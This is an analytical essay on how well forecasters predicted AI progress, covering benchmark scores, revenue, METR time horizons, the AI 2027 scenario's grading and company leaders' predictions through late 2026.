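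Respondents underestimated revenue the most. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, so they were extrapolating exponentially.

An outdated starting point and an underestimate of growth each account for about half of this error on a log scale. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, while actual growth from the updated figure was about 4.8-fold. Better data would have fixed the starting point without any exponential correction.

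The same people expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share of about 0.6%.

### LEAP's forecasts and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started a more representative group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

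In the first survey, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 31% at the end of 2025, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. The public expected 27%, 38% and 50%. Todd reports that the score reached about 41% in 2025 and 94% by September 2026. LEAP had no question about the end of 2026, but the midpoint between the experts' forecasts for 2025 and 2027 is 43%.

The median expert gave AI only a 25% chance of scoring above 93% by the end of 2030. AI passed 93% more than four years before then.

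In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2, a new OpenAI model, reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five of 15 problems and that the leading models had previously solved one each. With so few problems, one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points. Even so, the 14% forecast was clearly too low, since it amounts to only about two problems.

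Other forecasts for the end of 2026 also look too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by then, but Todd reports that the two companies had $100 billion by July. In spring 2026, experts expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model was close to that before the survey closed.

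The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias because an underestimate for the end of 2026 can become obvious in May, while an overestimate usually can't until the year is over. Some longer forecasts also remain open. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, discusses the median superforecaster's expectation that AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. By July 2026, AI had roughly matched them but not clearly passed them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

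### Why 2025 looked easy and 2026 did not

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey were unusually optimistic about AI progress, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But their optimism explains less of the difference on FrontierMath than we might expect.

LEAP's experts saw a starting score of 19%, which Epoch AI had measured in April 2025, while the starting score in the AI 2025 survey was 24% once it included o3. The LEAP experts forecast a rise of 0.65 in log-odds over eight and a half months, and the AI 2025 respondents forecast a rise of 0.75 over a full year, so the LEAP experts expected slightly faster progress from a lower starting score. The comparison is rough because some AI 2025 respondents answered before the score included o3 and saw only 2%.

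A bigger reason is that progress sped up. FrontierMath's log-odds rose by 1.1 between April and December 2025 and by 3.1 over the next eight and a half months. The table shows what simple extrapolation would have predicted, assuming the benchmark's first score dates from mid-November 2024.

| Forecast | Past scores used | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
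| Made in April 2025 for December 2025 | 2% to 19%, over 5 months | 48% | 94% | 41% |
| Made in December 2025 for September 2026 | 19% to 41%, over 8.5 months | 62% | 67% | 94% |
| Made in December 2025 for September 2026 | 2% to 41%, over 13.5 months | 65% | 86% | 94% |

In April 2025, log-odds extrapolation would have been far too high because it would have extended the jump from o3 through the rest of the year. By December, it was better than a straight line in percentage points but still too low, and the size of the improvement depended on how far back the forecaster looked.

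FrontierMath happened to advance at about the pace that the AI 2025 group expected, and then it advanced much faster, so the forecasters of 2025 weren't necessarily more skillful than those of 2026. The 2025 group had already substantially underestimated other outcomes for that year, such as Cybench performance and revenue.

### Solving a famous problem in mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. Todd reports that their median date for solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid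 flow.

LEAP's panel did better but was still surprised. *Wave 2* (2025) covers answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Events with a 20% chance do happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that the experts were poorly calibrated, but this one came after about a year, well before 2030.

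An exponential correction is hard to apply here because the first solution to a famous problem isn't part of a growing series. A forecaster could extrapolate the trend in benchmark scores, but would still have to decide which score means a system can produce a new proof. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

### What forecasters wrote about their reasons

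Murphy and colleagues collected written explanations from LEAP's panelists. Panelists who gave high FrontierMath forecasts often cited earlier benchmarks, such as MATH, where scores had risen from 7% to 72% in about two years. One panelist expected progress to speed up as scores approached 50%, as an S-curve implies.

Many forecasters who gave low estimates doubted the trend would last. Some thought AI was already on the flat part of its S-curve. Others pointed to a shortage of good mathematical data, doubted that language models could be creative enough, or thought companies would have little reason to keep improving on this benchmark. Any of these concerns could have proved correct, and each is a reason to damp a trend.

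Exponential growth bias alone can't explain why the median expert forecast a score of only 55% for the end of 2027. Scores rose from 2% in November 2024 to 19% in April 2025, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100% around April 2027, so even someone who assumed linear growth would have predicted a much higher score. Much of the early rise came from a single model, which was a good reason not to extend the line that far.

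The experts also expected progress, measured in log-odds, to slow from 0.9 a year during 2025 to 0.5 a year through 2027 and 0.3 a year after that. A correction that only switched from percentage points to log-odds would not have removed this expected slowdown.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a superforecaster's prediction that self-driving cars' share of American ride-hailing trips would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. The superforecaster also assumed compound growth, but at a slower rate, and he worried that an accident could lead to tighter regulation. We don't yet know who was right, but it would be a mistake to raise his forecast on the assumption that he had ignored compounding.

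Starting figures also caused problems in LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that generative AI was assisting about 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the source supports an estimate of around 4%, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Todd reports that most panelists expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the outcome was 5.7%. Their forecast was too low even though they expected use to double, when it had probably grown by less than half.

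In the AI 2025 survey, people who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often said that the tasks were hard, rather than extrapolating from past scores. They also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking abilities. An exponential correction might have helped with the failure to extrapolate, but not with the assumption about reporting.

Written reasons are an imperfect guide. Only 33 of the 421 people in the AI 2025 survey explained their revenue forecasts, and some of them may have chosen a number by intuition and justified it afterward. Exponential growth bias probably contributed to some low forecasts, as Todd admits it did to his, but the evidence points more often to doubts about the trend, outdated information and unexpected acceleration.

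Forecasters have also begun to correct themselves. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average estimate by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20. Applying a correction based on the misses of 2025 to these newer forecasts may therefore adjust for the same errors twice.

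### Ranges that are too narrow on both sides

In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, they gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. Carlini (2025) could already tell that the ranges were too narrow, although it was too early to grade the forecasts.

For one question, respondents gave ranges for the share of participants AI would beat in a major programming contest. No possible answer fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the respondents had to be wrong. Well-calibrated people can all miss on a single question, but Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

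Overconfidence affected both people who expected AI to put everyone out of work soon and people who thought language models would never do anything useful. An exponential correction might improve the skeptics' central estimates, but it would make the first group forecast even faster progress. It wouldn't make either group appropriately uncertain.

Some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Doubling both ends gives $600 billion to $1 trillion, which is a wider range in dollars but the same width on a logarithmic scale. Another respondent gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion, which is almost certain to contain the answer but is too wide to be much help to an investor.

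Forecasters can also widen a range by combining several experts' ranges, which takes in the experts' disagreement. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between panelists accounted for 51% of the total variance in forecasts, and each panelist's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A single expert's range therefore misses about half of the variance. Combining ranges wouldn't have been enough for FrontierMath, however, if the experts had all made the same mistake.

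## Forecasts that AI progress would stay exponential or accelerate

Most of LEAP's experts expected AI progress to slow. Other forecasters expected it to keep growing at a constant percentage rate or to speed up. Many of them relied on time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

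### What a time horizon measures

METR hires professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

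log-odds of success = b × ln(h / t),

where b shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a b of about 0.8, so GPT-5 had roughly a two-thirds chance on a one-hour task and a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system works alone. When AI systems complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The people who set the times were new to each project, so someone familiar with it might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

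A tenfold increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. If horizons keep doubling at the same pace beyond half an hour, underlying progress must have sped up.

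### Doubling times since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Only six data points supported the speed-up, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for AI's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Progress had still disappointed some people. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by then, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved.

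METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and the new data showed horizons growing about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and it reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months.

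Growth since 2019 as a whole has been faster than exponential, but a single rise in the growth rate around 2024 would explain this as well as continuous acceleration would. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR saw no slowdown that would justify an S-curve.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. A bigger worry is that METR may have recruited stronger people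 for the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

### Schrittwieser's predictions

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. It compares skeptics of AI progress to people who dismissed COVID-19 while cases were still few. Schrittwieser extended METR's trend and predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

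The first prediction came true early if a 50% success rate is enough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, though *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the required success rate is 80%, the prediction probably came true late or hasn't come true yet. The 80% horizon was about three hours in April, and in October Todd still described a forecast of six hours by the end of the year as on track.

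The forecast of eight hours was also less bold than the essay's title suggests. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives 6.6 hours by the end of June 2026, and Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time gives about 12.5 hours, so the forecast is closer to the slower trend.

The second prediction comes due in a few weeks and will be hard to grade. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a model could match experts on short, well-defined work in many industries and fail at longer projects in all of them. METR (2026) concluded in June that Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The third prediction isn't due yet, and it could hardly fail because "many tasks" is so vague.

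### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025, a scenario in which AI systems automate coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent within the year. Its chart of time horizons shows faster-than-exponential growth.

The next table shows how much this matters. Each row starts from an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, which OpenAI's o3 reached in April 2025.

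| Assumption | April 2026 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.1 hours | 3.6 hours | 12 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 2.7 hours | 21 hours | 170 hours |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 3.5 hours | 140 hours | 1.3 million hours |

The actual figure for April 2026 was about three hours. The seven-month trend was clearly too slow, but the other two assumptions were about equally accurate. A year of data isn't enough to distinguish a fast exponential from an accelerating curve, although the two curves differ by a factor of more than 7,000 two years later.

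Critics of the AI 2027 model mainly objected that a curve with ever-shorter doubling times largely assumes its conclusion. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect this total, so even an AI system that could manage only one-second tasks in April 2025 would have an unlimited horizon by August 2028. The date does depend on the 10% figure, which nobody can estimate well, and using 5% instead would double the wait to 80 months.

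The best argument for some acceleration is that an AI system as good as people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. If such a system ever arrives, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a good reason to allow for acceleration, but it doesn't show when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be.

In its response to the critique, the AI Futures Project argued that an uncertain model can still be useful because people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, such as whether to start law school. That is true, but a rough guess with a wide range would serve the same purpose. The model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had a later median of 2030 because the model might contain mistakes. In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate.

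By then the group had partly accepted the objection. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, including strong disagreement about acceleration. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The simplest version of their forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that companies would rather give up human engineers than AI once uplift reached 20. Uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028.

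This rule does not require acceleration, but its forecast depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in a survey. With the same doubling time, the forecast date is May 2029 if the current uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

### Two grades for the same time horizons

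In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They estimated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. For time horizons, they gave two figures, 1.04 and 0.66.

The difference comes from a mistake in the original chart, whose curve did not match the model's trajectories. Time horizons were slightly ahead of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027 (1.04), but well behind the curve that readers saw (0.66). GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes was therefore strong evidence against the chart, which showed four hours at the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's post noted this gap in August 2025 but took it as strong evidence against the accelerating model.

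Neither figure shows whether the assumption was sound. The run behind the 1.04 was chosen after the fact, though by a reasonable rule, and readers in 2025 could only use the chart. Lifland and Kokotajlo say their newer model would have scored between the two figures if they had used it in April 2025.

Across all the numerical predictions, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The grade depends on the weighting. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would then dominate. Results in particular areas varied:

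- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- AI sped up research much less than predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start.

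A critic at Second Thoughts points out that research uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centers, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Todd's figures support the reply. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research.

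The authors also used their grade to correct the scenario's dates. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, the grade from February, the rise to superintelligence shifts from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the grade to about 75%, and in August the authors gave a range of 70–90%. A correction based on the February grade would have moved the dates too far. The authors meant the scenario as their single most likely path, which was earlier than their median forecast, so a grade somewhat below 100% is unsurprising.

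### Benchmarks and real work

Models performed less impressively on work that requires judgment in the November update to METR's chart. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, which is harder to do for choosing a research direction.

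*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecast time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the original AI 2027 curve, the ratios were 111 and 114. If Naam used the curve as first published, some of the AI 2027 gap comes from the charting error.

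If the gap stayed fixed at a factor of 33, progress on real work would follow the same exponential, only about 18 months later, given a doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Four months at one company is very little data, but if the gap keeps widening, even the plain exponential overstates progress on real work.

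### Acceleration at Anthropic

In 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic checking whether AI was speeding up AI research, the feedback that AI 2027 relies on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

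METR would not be surprised if Anthropic were improving its models at anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers this to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

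Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that the published scores also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, which would still be acceleration, but less of it. Time horizons show no comparable change, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months in both January and November, though they cover different models and the newest models are hard to measure.

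The AI 2027 team has changed its forecasts considerably. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the team had shortened its estimates of the doubling time. The August update changed little. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's later assessment to mean that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in AI 2027. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

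All of them now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Most of the change in their forecasts doesn't depend on further acceleration. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent, faster pace gives the second half of 2027, while their full model, which adds more acceleration, gives February 2027. An exponential extrapolation of staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028.

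The model was probably overconfident, because it gave less than a 4% chance to something its authors now believe has happened. This time it predicted slower progress than occurred, after a year in which the group had worried that its forecasts were too fast. The update depends heavily on one assessment with a wide range, so it could reverse again.

### Halfway between two trends

Todd's forecasts show how much a forecast depends on the chosen growth rate, even when the forecaster knows that growth compounds. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a rate about halfway between it and the older, slower trend. Progress stayed on the fast trend, so most of these forecasts were too low.

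In the earlier example, a growth rate midway between the seven-month and four-month trends doubles the horizon every 5.1 months. At that rate, a horizon of 20 minutes in April 2025 would grow to 1.7 hours a year later, a little over half the actual figure. The compromise was reasonable when Todd made it, because Farmer and Lafond had found that longer records gave better forecasts of technology costs than a few recent years did.

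Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. If the work week reported in November is a 50% horizon, the outcome is already near that 80th percentile.

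Cotra also underestimated progress in an influential earlier model of when advanced AI would arrive. The model assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the real figure was 200%, according to a retrospective by Alexander that a reader quotes in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra had considered this the least certain part of the model. The error was large enough to spoil the whole estimate, even though the forecasts of spending and hardware were close.

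Todd's formal forecasts included a score of 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but AI had already scored about three times that by September. Todd also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Todd's revenue forecast, however, may have been too high. Its median was $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, compared with $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in July.

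Among these forecasters, those who expected a slowdown did worst, those who extended the recent exponential did well, and those who assumed acceleration predicted slightly too much progress on most measures until late 2026. This ranking comes from one technology over about 18 months. The outcomes aren't independent, since the same few models raised benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue together. If companies had cut their spending on AI in 2025, most of the errors could have reversed direction together.

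### When company leaders say "six months"

Under Todd's discount, a company leader's forecast of "six months" means six to 18 months. Two of the leaders' best-known predictions for 2025 are a useful test of the discount because critics often cite them as failures.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Tripling the six months moves the deadline from September 2025 to September 2026. Intelligibberish complains in *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) that the claim "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" once the time was up. For Anthropic's own code, the longer deadline may be enough or even unnecessary. For all the world's code, there is no reliable count, and a longer deadline doesn't make the claim's scope any clearer. The prediction also sounds more dramatic than it is, because AI can write most of the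 code without doing most of the work, as Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up for engineers shows.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) scores this prediction four out of ten, because agents existed but 74% of companies were still struggling to use AI beyond trials. *AI 2027* was more accurate. It predicted that in 2025 agents for everyday tasks would struggle to find widespread use while coding agents began to transform their field, and its authors judge both parts broadly correct. Tripling Altman's lead time moves his deadline to the end of 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the discount improves his forecast.

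Stretching the dates works less well for longer forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praises the company for making a prediction but calls it unlikely to come true. Tripling the lead time extends the range to about 2031, making it too wide to be much help. Stretching the dates also fails for leaders who keep renewing a forecast. According to Intelligibberish, Elon Musk has predicted human-level AI within a year for several years running.

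Famous misses are a biased sample, since routine predictions that come true rarely get written about. The annual State of AI Report grades all its year-ahead forecasts, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reviews the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which extended trends to predict human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, and a different date would not have corrected it.

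### Jobs and GDP

Forecasts that the wider economy would change little were right. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of it would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most other forecasters agreed. By October 2026, AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment. Raising these forecasts because AI forecasts tend to be too low would have made them worse.

This is partly because AI started very small. Annual revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of the American economy, and much of that revenue comes from other countries. Revenue could double without visibly changing GDP. Adoption also takes time, and tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring are only a fraction of most jobs.

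Forecasts that AI revenue will keep growing exponentially and forecasts of little economic change can't both stay right indefinitely. If revenue tripled every year from $100 billion, it would reach $2.7 trillion after three years, or about 9% of today's American GDP. Growth would have to slow well before then, or the forecasts of little economic change would start to fail.
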